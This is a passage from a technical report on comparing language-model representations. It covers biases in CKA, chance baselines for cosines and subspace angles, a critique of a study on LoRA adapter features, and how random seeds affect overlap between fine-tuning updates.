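Despite this drawback, weighting by variance lets CKA distinguish between models in cases where some other measures can't. Kornblith and colleagues proved that if a measure is unaffected by any invertible linear transformation, and so ignores the relative scale of directions, it generally gives every pair of models the same score when the activations have at least as many dimensions as there are inputs. This problem would be common with language models, because their activations have thousands of dimensions and researchers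 often compare them on a few hundred prompts.

### Tests on known differences

Kornblith and colleagues tested CKA on ten convolutional image networks with the same ten-layer design but different random initializations. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another, which should be the layer at the same depth. Linear CKA identified the correct layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and between 1.4% and 15.1% for several versions of canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds pairs of directions whose scores correlate. This result made CKA popular, but its advantage was much smaller on transformers, where every measure did better than chance. A nonlinear version of CKA and one form of CCA did slightly better than the others.

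Matching layers tests whether a measure ignores unimportant differences between training runs. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, also tested whether measures detect important differences. They took the last layer of BERT, an early transformer language model, and deleted its principal components one at a time, starting with the smallest. They counted a difference as detectable once it exceeded the average difference between BERT models pretrained with different random seeds. They also trained probes for sentence sentiment to see how much usable information remained.

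| Measure | Components deleted before the change was detectable | Probe accuracy at that point (80% at the start, 50% by guessing) |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |

CKA did not detect the deletion until the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. Projection-weighted CCA was the most sensitive to the deletion, but it was also too sensitive to the random seed. It gave a larger distance between the seventh layers of two BERT models with different seeds than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model. The Procrustes distance, which is the difference that remains after rotating one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible, was a reasonable compromise.

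The threshold in this experiment is stricter than fine-tuning requires. Two separately pretrained models differ far more than a model and its fine-tuned copy, so a much smaller drop in CKA can be meaningful after fine-tuning if repeated runs produce it consistently. As in the deletion example, however, a change confined to small components may barely lower CKA.

CKA can also fall when nothing important has changed. Raju cites a 2023 study by Davari and colleagues, who altered CKA scores substantially without a corresponding change in the models' behaviour. A CKA score, whether high or low, is therefore weak evidence about whether behaviour changed.

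### Too few inputs and too few neurons

The ordinary CKA formula gives high scores to unrelated activations when the inputs are few and the dimensions are many. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, compared a random matrix with 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns to other random matrices with between 10 and 250,000 columns. The score rose steadily with the number of columns, although the matrices had nothing in common. An approximation that they give for random data simplifies, when both sets have d dimensions and there are n inputs, to

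CKA ≈ d / (d + n + 1).

For two models 4,096 dimensions wide and 150 prompts, this is 0.96.

The diagonals of the two tables cause most of the problem. Each diagonal entry is the inner product of an input's activation with itself, which is always positive. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the other entries are small by comparison, and the large diagonals make the tables look alike.

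The debiased version of CKA removes the diagonal. It sets the diagonal entries of each table to zero, and replaces every other entry aᵢⱼ by

aᵢⱼ − (sum of row i + sum of column j)/(n − 2) + (sum of all entries)/((n − 1)(n − 2)).

The debiased score is the cosine between the two corrected tables, so it can be slightly negative. In Murphy and colleagues' experiments, it stayed near zero for random matrices of every size.

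They also compared image networks with brain scans of people who had viewed the same 720 images. Shuffling the scans so that they no longer matched the images barely changed ordinary CKA. Debiased CKA fell to zero for shuffled scans and was positive for correctly matched ones, mainly in early visual areas. An analyst using only ordinary CKA could have mistaken the general structure of brain scans for a shared response to the images.

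Real activations are less spread out than random numbers, so the bias is usually smaller than the approximation suggests. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give an exact formula for the average ordinary CKA after shuffling one model's inputs:

average CKA = √(r_X r_Y) / (n − 1),

where r_X and r_Y are the effective ranks of the centered activations, by the same definition as for a weight update. If both are 10 and there are 150 inputs, the chance score is about 0.07. For debiased CKA, they proved that the average is exactly zero and that the typical deviation is √(2/(n(n − 3))). That is about 0.01 for 150 inputs and 0.05 for 30.

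Recording too few neurons has the opposite effect and makes CKA too low. Kang and colleagues studied this by holding the inputs fixed and sampling neurons at random. CKA falls because the sample's principal components are mixtures of the true ones, with the weaker components affected first. In one simulation, the two full populations were identical, so the true score was 1, but samples of about 20 neurons gave substantially lower scores. Their correction assumes that the true variances follow a power law, estimates how much the components have mixed, and uses that to estimate the likely score for the whole population. In the simulation, it recovered a value close to 1.

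This second bias matters less for language models, because researchers can record every dimension of the residual stream. It would matter if an analyst kept only a sample of neurons or a small random projection to save memory.

### Calibrating a score

A more general correction is to measure the chance level directly. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, shuffle the inputs of one model many times, recompute the score each time, and take roughly the 95th percentile of the results as a threshold τ. The calibrated score is

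(CKA − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if CKA is below τ. Shuffling preserves each model's variances and breaks only the link between the models, so this method needs no formula for the bias and works for other measures too.

Searching for the best match among many layers creates a separate bias, since the highest of many chance scores will be higher than a typical one. Gröger and colleagues therefore repeat the whole search after each shuffle, applying the same shuffle to every layer. They used this method to re-examine the claim that vision and language models grow more alike as they become more capable. Across 204 pairs of models, the correlation between linear CKA and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration. The correlation remained about 0.85 for a measure of whether each input has the same nearest neighbours in both models.

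Shi and colleagues dispute what the drop in CKA means. The chance level is highest for layers with a large effective rank, which may not be the layers that match best. Calibrating the maximum over all layers can therefore subtract too much from some models and reverse a real trend. For the LLaMA family, calibration changed the correlation with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. The trend stayed positive when they compared layers chosen in advance, at the middle or the end of the language model.

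Fine-tuning largely avoids this dispute, because each layer has an obvious counterpart in the original model and no search is needed. But shuffling is also less informative here, because it tests whether two models are related at all, and a fine-tuned model is related to the model it came from. A more useful baseline is a matched control, in which the original model is trained on harmless data of the same length and format. If this lowers CKA as much as training on the data under study, the drop is not specific to that data.

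### CKA between projected activations

You can use CKA to compare activations along particular directions by first projecting the activations onto them. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2026) trained one probe to detect the correct answer and another to detect the model's answer. Each probe defines a subspace of at most three dimensions. They projected the same residual-stream activations onto each subspace and computed CKA between the two sets of projections.

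The scores were between 0.4 and 0.8. Replacing one of the subspaces with random subspaces of the same dimension gave scores of at most about 0.2, so the two probes separated the questions in more similar ways than chance would explain. But in later layers, the principal angles between the probes' subspaces approached 90°, almost as large as for random subspaces.

Both results can be true because activations in the residual stream vary much more in some directions than in others, and scores along perpendicular directions can be correlated. When each side of the comparison has only one direction, CKA is the squared correlation between the two sets of scores. If the questions that score highly along one direction also score highly along the other, CKA is high whatever the angle between the two directions.

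The same method could compare an update's v vector with a probe, to test whether the inputs that activate the update are also the inputs that contain the concept. The baseline of 0.2 would not apply, because it depends on the model, the inputs and the number of dimensions. Each comparison needs its own baseline, computed from random subspaces.

### Locating a change in a language model

CKA is most useful for finding which layers fine-tuning changed most. Merchant and colleagues found in 2020, using other methods, that fine-tuning mainly alters BERT's top layers, as *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) recounts. More recent work has found a similar pattern in larger models. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports that CKA fell furthest in the later layers of four models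 on every task tested. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports that the changes in robot-control models built on Llama-2 were concentrated in the final third of the layers.

These profiles can be very consistent. In *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026), CKA on 150 prompts fell furthest at the third-to-last layer. Paraphrasing the prompts or repeating the fine-tuning with other random seeds gave nearly the same profile (correlations of 0.99). The paper treats the result as correlational because it identifies a candidate location but doesn't show that the change there causes the new behaviour.

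A change that an early layer writes to the residual stream persists into later layers, which can amplify it. The largest drop in CKA may therefore occur at a much later layer than the one whose weight update caused it.

Patching can check this by copying activations from one model into another and observing whether the output changes. *ParaBridge* (2026) describes a speech model fine-tuned to take account of how a person speaks as well as what they say. CKA between the fine-tuned and original models stayed above 0.998 through layer 46 and fell clearly only at the last two layers, 47 and 48. Copying the fine-tuned model's activations into the original hardly affected the output at layers 6 to 42 but changed it substantially at layer 47, so in this case the layers that CKA identified were also the ones that mattered for behaviour.

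CKA also suits coarse comparisons between several fine-tuned models. *One Model to Translate Them All?* (2026) compared models fine-tuned to translate different languages. At layer 36, their activations often had a CKA above 0.95 on the source side of translation, but sometimes below 0.20 on the target side. A difference that large is unlikely to come from the choice of cutoff or a slight bias, and suggests that merging the models' weights would be harder on the target side.

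Low scores are harder to interpret when one side of the comparison is only the adapter's contribution. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) found a minimum CKA of about 0.05 between the base activations and what the LoRA added to them. However, a LoRA could score that low even while writing along a direction the base model already uses, if it did so in response to different inputs.

For a small, specific change, a probe is often a better tool. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) varied the instructions given to 14 language models instead of their weights. Probes identified the category of instruction at every layer, with an average accuracy of 97.8% (chance was 21%). CKA between the conditions ranged from 0.88 to 1, and stayed near 1 for safety instructions. The paper concludes that the models encoded these instructions without reorganising their computation, and it relies on separate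 causal experiments to link such reorganisation to behaviour. On its own, a CKA near 1 would also be consistent with a safety instruction that acts through a few low-variance directions.

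## How much overlap would chance give?

Two unrelated directions in a residual stream with thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular, but rarely exactly so. The overlap expected by chance is larger when you compare subspaces instead of single directions, or when you search a large dictionary for the closest match. A score is evidence of a relationship only if it exceeds the chance level, which is the score for random directions or subspaces of the same dimensions.

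### Random directions and subspaces

Suppose one direction is fixed and the other is a random unit vector in d dimensions, equally likely to point anywhere. If you rotate the axes so that the fixed direction becomes the first axis, the cosine between the two is the random vector's first coordinate. The squares of its d coordinates add up to 1 and, by symmetry, have the same average, so the average squared cosine is 1/d. Positive and negative cosines are equally likely, so the cosine has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d.

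*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026), a paper on text search, derives the full distribution of the cosine between two random directions. With 768 dimensions, the standard deviation is 0.036, and over 99% of random pairs have a cosine between −0.108 and 0.108. With 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation is 0.016. A cosine of 0.05 could therefore easily arise by chance with 768 dimensions, but it is more than three standard deviations from zero with 4,096. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013) proved in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* that the angle between random directions is nearly normally distributed around 90° when there are many dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, its standard deviation is 0.9°.

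Random directions in a stream of that width have an average absolute cosine of 0.012. Hsu and colleagues found values of 0.01 to 0.05 for LoRA output directions, which would range from about chance to about four times chance.

The same argument extends to subspaces. Every entry of the table UᵀQ is the cosine between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other, so its average square is 1/d. The table has k₁ × k₂ entries, and subspace overlap divides the sum of their squares by the smaller dimension:

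expected overlap = k₁k₂ / (d × min(k₁, k₂)) = max(k₁, k₂) / d.

Ponkshe and colleagues use this formula as their baseline. Of the two subspaces, only the larger one's dimension affects the result. In 4,096 dimensions, the expected overlap with a 16-dimensional subspace is 0.0039, both for a single direction and for another 16-dimensional subspace. If the larger subspace has 1,024 dimensions, the expected overlap is 0.25. The baseline can therefore differ between matrices, because their rule keeps as many directions as it takes to reach a set share of the energy. An overlap of 0.3 is close to chance for a matrix where the rule keeps 1,024 directions, but 77 times chance where it keeps 16.

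Projection energy has a similar chance level. It is a weighted average of the shares ‖Qᵀuᵢ‖², each of which averages k/d for a random k-dimensional basis, so the energy also averages k/d, whatever the update's rank or strengths. For a rank-one update, its variance is

2k(d − k) / (d²(d + 2)).

With d = 4,096 and k = 16, the mean projection energy is 0.0039 and the standard deviation is about 0.0014. A value of 0.02 is almost 12 standard deviations above the mean, and fewer than one random basis in a billion would reach it. The corresponding angle is 82°, which is close to perpendicular but smaller than the angle of about 86° for a typical random basis.

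Higher-rank updates have the same mean energy by chance but a narrower spread, because the energy averages over several directions. The standard deviation is roughly √(2k/r)/d, where r is the update's effective rank. If r is 4, it falls to about 0.0007 in this example. A score can therefore be far above chance and still small in absolute terms. For example, an energy of 0.02 leaves 98% of the update's squared strength outside the interpretable basis.

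Ponkshe and colleagues found projection energy at its chance level. They subtracted a base model's weights from those of its safety-aligned version and treated the top directions of the difference as a candidate "safety subspace". They then fine-tuned the aligned model on maths problems or harmful responses, and measured how much of the new update's energy lay in that subspace. For comparison, they used singular directions picked at random from the same difference, and the top directions of a random matrix. For both kinds of training data, the energy rose linearly with the number of directions in all three cases, as k/d predicts, so by this measure neither kind of fine-tuning favoured the alignment directions.

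### Chance angles depend on dimension

The same chance levels can also be expressed as angles. Park and colleagues compared the subspaces of two probes for multiple-choice answers and calculated a random baseline of 88.7°. They drew pairs of random weight matrices in about 4,000 dimensions, processed them as they had processed the probes, and averaged the principal angles over 100 samples. Each subspace had at most three dimensions, because subtracting the average of a probe's four answer directions leaves at most three independent directions.

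That baseline does not apply to larger subspaces. As the dimension of two subspaces grows, they have more opportunities to come close, and their average angle falls. Aubrun (2021), in *Principal angles between random subspaces and polynomials in two free projections*, derived the distribution of the angles when the number of dimensions is large. For two subspaces that each occupy a fraction α = k/d of the space, up to one half, the density of an angle θ is

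√(4α(1 − α) − cos²θ) / (πα sin θ).

The angles range from arccos √(4α(1 − α)) to 90°. If each subspace occupies half the space, the angles are spread evenly between 0° and 90°, so even unrelated subspaces have a mean angle of 45°. Interpreting a mean angle therefore requires knowing both k and d.

### The best match in a large dictionary

Analysts using sparse autoencoders often compare a direction with every feature in a dictionary and report the highest cosine. Among thousands of random pairs of directions, a few will have unusually high cosines by chance, even though any single pair is unlikely to.

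If a single random cosine exceeds some value t with probability p, the probability that none of n independent cosines exceeds it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to one half gives the median best match, and for large n the answer is p ≈ 0.69/n. With 16,384 features, p is about 1 in 23,600. A normal variable has that probability of being more than 3.93 standard deviations above its mean. In 3,584 dimensions, one standard deviation of the cosine is 1/√3584, or 0.0167, so the median best match is about 0.066. The same calculation for other dictionary sizes gives:

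| Features searched | Median best cosine by chance in 3,584 dimensions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.041 |
| 1,000 | 0.053 |
| 16,384 | 0.066 |
| 131,072 | 0.073 |
| 2.1 million | 0.083 |

The chance level rises with the number of features, quickly at first and then slowly, and going from 100 features to 2.1 million only doubles it. These figures include only positive cosines. A search that ignores sign has the same chance level as one over a dictionary twice as large. Similar features lower the level slightly because they amount to fewer independent attempts.

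Searching over many pairs further raises the highest overlap expected by chance. Cai and colleagues derived the distribution of the smallest angle among all pairs in a set of random vectors, and related it to the strongest spurious correlation among many unrelated variables. Comparing two dictionaries of 16,384 features each involves 268 million pairs, and in 3,584 dimensions the highest cosine among them would be about 0.097 by chance.

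### "Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters" compared with chance

These chance levels change the interpretation of *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, a May 2026 study that directly compares a model's known features with what LoRA adds to the model. It trained LoRAs of rank 4, 8, 16 and 32 for the attention matrices of Gemma-2-9B on 10,000 examples from Alpaca, a dataset of instructions and responses. The model's residual stream has 3,584 dimensions.

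The study ran 2,000 prompts through the model with and without each LoRA and took the difference in activations at six layers. It then trained 24 sparse autoencoders on these differences, one for each combination of rank and layer, and each learned 16,384 features. The study compared these with the 16,384 features per layer in Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders trained on the original model.

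The paper writes the difference as BAx, which is the change in the output of a single adapted matrix. The difference in the residual stream after layer 18 also includes the effects of every earlier adapter, passed through the layers in between. The study therefore measures activation shifts, which reflect the weight updates only indirectly.

The average best cosine between an adapter feature and a base feature was about 0.071. The paper gives the expected value for random vectors as approximately zero and concludes that the alignment is weak, barely above random. But zero is the expected cosine of a single random pair, and the study took the highest of 16,384 cosines, which is expected to be above zero even for random vectors. The chance column in the table below was calculated for this report from the formulas above.

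| Measure | Reported | Chance (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|
| Median best cosine | 0.0655 to 0.0671 | 0.0656 |
| Mean best cosine | 0.0701 to 0.0714 | 0.0663 |
| Mean principal angle, 256 dimensions each | 73.7° | 76.6° |
| Principal angles above 70° | 66% | 75% |
| Principal angles below 20° | 0% | 0% |

The median adapter feature is no closer to a base feature than a random direction would be. This supports the paper's view that most adapter features are unlike base features, and does so more strongly than the paper's own comparison with a baseline of zero. But the result would be the same if many features had barely moved from their random initial values, which can happen when a large autoencoder has little training data. The study doesn't report how many of its features were ever active.

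Between 0.2% and 0.6% of features, or roughly 40 to 100 per autoencoder, did match, with a best cosine of at least 0.3. That is 18 standard deviations for a single pair and would essentially never happen by chance. Two or three of the matching features in each autoencoder had a cosine above 0.7. These features don't show up in the average, but they are the clearest evidence in the study that the adapter used existing directions.

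The principal angles are evidence against the paper's conclusion that the subspaces are substantially separated. The paper describes a mean of about 74°, with no angle below 20°, as rigorous confirmation of this separation. By Aubrun's formula, random subspaces of this size would have a mean angle of 76.6° and a smallest angle of about 59°, so we would expect no small angles by chance. The mean for a random pair would differ from 76.6° by less than a tenth of a degree. The reported means ranged from 72.4° to 75.0°, so the two subspaces were slightly closer than chance at every rank and layer.

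The paper also reports that the mean angle stayed within 2° of these values when it kept 64, 128, 256 or 512 dimensions, and takes this as evidence that the result is robust. Chance would have changed it by 13°:

| Dimensions kept from each dictionary | Mean angle by chance (own calculation) | Smallest angle by chance (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 83.5° | 75° |
| 128 | 80.7° | 68° |
| 256 | 76.6° | 59° |
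| 512 | 70.5° | 46° |

A mean angle that stays near 73.7° is therefore about 8° to 12° below chance with 64 dimensions and 1° to 5° above chance with 512. The leading directions of the two dictionaries overlap much more than random ones, and this excess disappears as the comparison includes weaker directions. The claim that the dictionaries are separate fits the weaker directions better than the leading ones.

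### What two base dictionaries would share

The paper lists the lack of a base-to-base comparison as a limitation. Two autoencoders trained on the same original activations do not learn identical features, so some of the difference between adapter and base features could come from training variation alone.

Experiments on other models suggest that training variation explains only part of the low overlap. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. They counted a feature as shared if its counterpart had a cosine of at least 0.7 on both the encoder and decoder sides. The pairs shared 42% of features on a small model, Pythia-160M, and 30% on Llama 3 8B, where the autoencoder had 131,000 features. In the adapter study, 0.01 to 0.02% of features met the same threshold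 using the decoder alone. Even the 30% figure is more than a thousand times higher.

That gap could still reflect the amount of training. Paulo and Belrose trained their Pythia autoencoders on eight billion tokens and found that longer training increased the agreement between seeds. The adapter study used about one million tokens. A fair control would be to train an autoencoder on one million of the original model's activations, with the same settings, and compare it with Gemma Scope. Comparing Gemma Scope's autoencoders with one another would not work as well, because its developers told Paulo and Belrose that they had initialised all of them with the same seed.

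Two dictionaries can also share a subspace without sharing features. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 with different seeds. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of the other runs, but one group of features reappeared in almost none. These unstable features lay in a similar subspace each time, but their directions within it differed between runs. A classifier trained to recognise unstable features in one run worked almost equally well in another. Removing unstable features did little harm to the autoencoder's reconstructions, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as stable ones.

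A poor best match is therefore weaker evidence of separation than a large angle between subspaces, but the subspace result must also be compared with chance. The unstable features had an effective dimension of 59 to 65% of GPT-2's width. Two random subspaces of that size would have an overlap of about 0.6, so the classifier's success in other runs is better evidence of a common region than high overlap alone.

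### The study's reconstruction and activation results

*Feature Geometry* also tested whether Gemma Scope could reconstruct the difference vectors. The relative error was between 1.13 and 2.46, where 1 is the error from always predicting zero. The new autoencoders had errors of 0.34 to 0.65 on unseen prompts. *Feature Geometry* concludes that tools built for a base model may miss what a LoRA adds, including in safety audits.

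The warning is reasonable, but the test doesn't show that LoRA is the cause. An autoencoder adds a fixed offset to every reconstruction and can only add features in positive amounts. Lee and Heimersheim (2024) point out in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* that subtracting one activation from another cancels the offset and leaves some features with negative amounts. Gemma Scope could therefore fail to reconstruct the difference between two ordinary activations of the original model, even if that difference consisted entirely of features in its dictionary. Such differences, scaled to the same length, would be a suitable control.

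The pattern across layers fits this explanation, because a fixed offset would distort a short vector more than a long one. The error was largest at layer 5, where the difference vectors had an average length of about 20, and mostly smaller in later layers, where they were up to 17 times as long. The advantage of the new autoencoders is also unsurprising, since they were trained on difference vectors and Gemma Scope was not.

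The study next measured what share of the Gemma Scope features that responded to the difference vector also responded to the original activation. The share was under 1% at layer 5 and 4 to 6% at layer 38. If 80 of the 16,384 features responded to a typical original activation, a randomly chosen feature would be among them 0.5% of the time. On that assumption, the overlap was near chance at layer 5 and about ten times chance at layer 38.

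Its third measure, CKA between the original activations and the differences, was about 0.05 to 0.08 at layer 18 but 0.55 to 0.69 at layers 32 and 38. The paper's conclusion gives the range as 0.05 to 0.35, which leaves out the two deepest layers. The principal angles hardly changed between layers while CKA varied more than tenfold, so the two measures lead to different conclusions about where the adapter departs from the base model.

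The most serious limitation is that the adapted models gave the same outputs as the original on the test prompts, although their training loss had fallen from about 2 to about 1. The author acknowledges that the study therefore could not check whether the adapter features cause any behaviour. The author also notes that the study used one seed and one dataset, and that training the autoencoders on more data might change the features they learned.

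### Random directions with realistic variance

All the chance levels so far assume that a random direction is equally likely to point anywhere. Activations are far from uniform, because most of their variation lies along relatively few directions. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024), two randomly chosen activations had an average cosine of about 0.42 after subtracting the autoencoder's fixed offset. If directions in GPT-2's 768-dimensional stream were uniform, a cosine of 0.42 would be more than 11 standard deviations from zero.

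Steering vectors and probes come from activations, and weight updates partly do too. In plain gradient descent, each training example changes a weight matrix by a multiple of gaᵀ, where a is the matrix's input and g is the gradient at its output. The update's v vectors are therefore combinations of activations the matrix received during training. Two directions that have large components in the same high-variance part of the stream will overlap more than uniform random ones, even if they have no concept in common.

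You can estimate the size of this effect from the activations' covariance matrix, which records how much they vary along every direction. If two independent random directions follow that covariance, their average squared cosine is approximately

Σλᵢ² / (Σλᵢ)²,

where the λᵢ are the variances along the principal components. This is 1 divided by the effective rank of the activations, so the effective rank takes the place of d. If a stream 4,096 wide has an effective rank of 50, chance gives a squared cosine of about 0.02 for a single pair of directions. The projection energy of 0.02 in the earlier example, which was 12 standard deviations above uniform chance for a 16-dimensional basis, would then be no higher than an unrelated pair of single directions would reach.

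To draw directions with matching variance:

1. Record many activations at the relevant layer, subtract their mean and compute the covariance matrix.
2. Find its principal components and their variances.
3. Draw an independent standard normal number for each component, multiply it by the square root of that component's variance, and add up the components with these weights.
4. Scale the result to length one for a single direction. For a k-dimensional subspace, draw k such vectors and convert them into perpendicular ones.
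5. Compute the overlap, and repeat many times to get its full distribution.

The number of recorded activations must be well above the number of dimensions, or the estimated variance in some directions will be zero. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations* used 32,000 activations, which is about 42 per dimension for the smallest GPT-2.

A finding can depend on which null is used. Earlier work had found that replacing a GPT-2 activation with its autoencoder reconstruction changed the model's predictions much more than a uniform random change of the same length, and described this as pathological. Lee and Heimersheim repeated the comparison with random changes that matched the activations' covariance, and most of the excess disappeared, although the result varied by layer. They made each random change by subtracting one random activation from another. Moving the original activation toward a random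 one would partly remove the original, making the effect too large for a fair baseline. Real activations are more clustered than a normal distribution, but differences between real activations gave almost the same results as differences between simulated ones.

Comparing overlap with a variance-matched null can also show that two subspaces are unusually far apart. Uniform chance for two 16-dimensional subspaces in 4,096 dimensions is 0.0039, so even a score of zero would be only slightly below it. Neuroscientists have more room to detect separation because they compare subspaces within the part of the space that neural activity occupies. For *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex*, Elsayed, Lara and colleagues (2016) recorded about 100 neurons in each of two monkeys as they prepared and then made a reach. They measured how much of the preparatory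 activity's variance lay in the top ten dimensions of the movement activity, relative to the most that any ten dimensions could capture. The result was close to zero and lower than for random dimensions drawn from the data's covariance, which is evidence of separation.

*Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* uses the same comparison as a significance test. It draws 1,000 random ten-dimensional subspaces from the covariance and reports the fraction with a lower overlap than the observed one. *Minimally dependent activity subspaces for working memory and motor preparation* tests for unusual closeness instead. It compares each principal angle with the corresponding angle from 1,000 random subspaces and counts it as significant if it is below the 5th percentile. Testing many angles this way increases the chance that at least one will be significant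 by chance alone.

An upper reference point is also useful, because noise lowers the overlap even between two samples from the same subspace. *Closed-loop error damping in human BCI using pre-error motor cortex activity* estimates it by splitting data from one condition into parts and measuring how well they align. The paper calls this a "chance alignment level", but it is the score to expect if the two sets differ only by noise. A random-subspace baseline instead gives the score for unrelated sets.

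The right covariance depends on which side of the update is being studied. For the read side, it should come from the inputs to the weight matrix, after any normalisation. For the write side, the covariance of the output gradients is closer to what shapes the u vectors, but the covariance of the residual stream is an easier, rougher substitute. Matching variance can also make the baseline too strict. For example, if half the recorded prompts are harmful requests, the random directions may partly reproduce the refusal direction. Recording activations on ordinary text reduces this problem.

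In the LoRA study, the leading 64 directions of the two dictionaries overlapped far more than uniformly random directions would. Shared high-variance directions alone might explain this. A null model could test this by drawing one set of directions from the covariance of the original activations and the other from the covariance of the difference vectors, then comparing their overlap with the observed overlap.

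## What besides shared learning can raise or lower overlap?

Two fine-tuning runs on the same model start from the same weights, usually share an optimiser and a prompt format, and may share a random seed. Any of these can raise the overlap between their updates above chance. Other choices, such as the rank of a LoRA or the number format of the stored weights, can lower the overlap between runs that learned the same thing. Comparing a score with random directions corrects for neither effect. Correcting for them requires a matched control, which is a second training run identical to the first except for the factor under study.

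### Runs that share a seed

LoRAs trained with the same seed start with the same random numbers in A. HydraLoRA and FedSA-LoRA, two methods for training several LoRAs together, are based on the observation that A matrices trained on different tasks look alike. Both papers attribute this similarity to shared knowledge, so their methods share A across tasks.

Ban and Ji tested this explanation by changing the seed. They trained rank-8 LoRAs on the query matrices of LLaMA2-7B, some on classification and some on summarisation, and computed the subspace overlap in each layer. The A matrices for the two tasks were highly similar when the runs shared a seed, but runs with different seeds had dissimilar A matrices even when trained on the same task. The B matrices depended less on the seed and were more alike than the A matrices across different seeds.

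Two LoRA A matrices initialized with the same seed end up alike mainly because they start identical and change little during training. Ban and Ji compared each matrix near the start of training with its final version and found that A had barely changed, while B had changed considerably. A second experiment, with two LoRAs trained on different mixtures of tasks, gave the same results.

In a test with eight tasks, a separate LoRA was trained on each task, and either the A matrices or the B matrices were periodically averaged across the LoRAs. Averaging B gave a mean score of 66.3 out of 100 across all the tasks, and averaging A gave 44.3. The score is based on how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. B therefore seems to hold more of what transfers between tasks.

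The similarity measure in the original LoRA paper uses the A matrices. Two runs with the same seed start with the same A, so a high score between them may only show that A changed little during training.

### Runs with different seeds

Using different seeds avoids this problem but makes the cosine between whole updates very small. *Mostly Reading* (Pulici, Chu and colleagues, 2026) derives the expected value of this cosine for two LoRAs that receive exactly the same gradients but start from independent A matrices. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the full weight matrix, whose input dimension is d_in, and suppose A stays close to its starting value.

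1. The gradient with respect to B is GAᵀ. B starts at zero, so plain gradient descent makes it a multiple of GAᵀ, and the update BA is a multiple of GAᵀA.
2. The r rows of a random A are nearly perpendicular and nearly equal in length, provided that r is much smaller than d_in. AᵀA is then close to a multiple of P, the projector onto the subspace that the rows span. The update is therefore proportional to GP, which is the full gradient restricted to r random input directions.
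3. On average, a random projector of this kind equals (r/d_in) times the identity matrix. The squared Frobenius norm of GP is therefore about (r/d_in)‖G‖_F².
4. For two runs with independent projectors P₁ and P₂, the expected inner product of GP₁ and GP₂ is (r/d_in)²‖G‖_F².
5. Dividing the inner product by the squared norm gives an expected cosine of about r/d_in.

For a width of 4,096 and a rank of 8, the cosine between the two runs' updates is 0.002, so the runs could receive identical gradients throughout training and still produce almost perpendicular updates. If they also shared a seed, their projectors would be the same and the cosine would be 1.

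When the gradients differ, the same argument gives a cosine of about r/d_in times the cosine between the gradients if the seeds are different, and roughly the cosine between the gradients if the seed is shared. In this example, changing the seed could lower the cosine by a factor of 512 with the same training data.

Comparisons between a LoRA's read side and a probe have a similar limit. If A stays at its random starting point, every v vector lies in a random r-dimensional subspace. The highest cosine any vector in this subspace can have with a fixed direction is about √(r/d_in), or 0.044 in the example. A low cosine between v and a probe may therefore reflect only the LoRA's low rank.

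The write side has no such limit, because the columns of GP are combinations of the columns of G for any seed. Suppose G has a single output direction u and a single input direction v, so that GP = u(Pv)ᵀ. Both runs then write exactly along u, while their read directions, P₁v and P₂v, are almost perpendicular. This could explain why Ban and Ji found more similarity between B matrices than between A matrices.

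### One LoRA for each of 150 articles

Pulici and colleagues used r/d_in as a reference for real LoRAs. For each of 150 Wikipedia articles, they trained a rank-8 LoRA on the article and questions about it, starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each time. They computed the cosine between every pair of updates and averaged it over 224 weight matrices. The mean across pairs was 0.0066, and all 11,175 pairs fell between 0.004 and 0.013.

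Whether the observed mean cosine of 0.0066 is high depends on the baseline. Random rank-8 updates would have an average cosine of zero with a standard deviation of about 0.00002, so even the lowest pair was 192 standard deviations above chance. The reference value for identical gradients, averaged over the same matrices, is 0.0018. The observed mean is nearly four times that, which suggests training moved the A matrices toward some common input directions.

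The result is compatible with A barely changing, because an identical component holding 0.5% of each update's energy would account for the whole difference. The reference is also approximate because it assumes plain gradient descent. These LoRAs were trained with AdamW, which rescales the gradient separately for each weight.

The training format may be one source of the common component. All 150 LoRAs learned to answer questions from a supplied text, using the same template. When the prompt included the article, a LoRA trained on a different article achieved 82% of the improvement over the original model that the article's own LoRA did. When the prompt omitted the article and tested recall of its facts, the other LoRA achieved only 2%. So the LoRAs had learned a common skill as well as the facts of their own articles. The paper did not test whether this skill raised the cosine.

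Although these cosines were very small, LoRAs for articles on similar subjects had more similar updates. The rank correlation between distance in the weights and distance in meaning was 0.24, and it was between 0.33 and 0.51 on three other models. On average, 71% of a LoRA's six nearest neighbours came from the same domain, such as biology or law, compared with 16% by chance.

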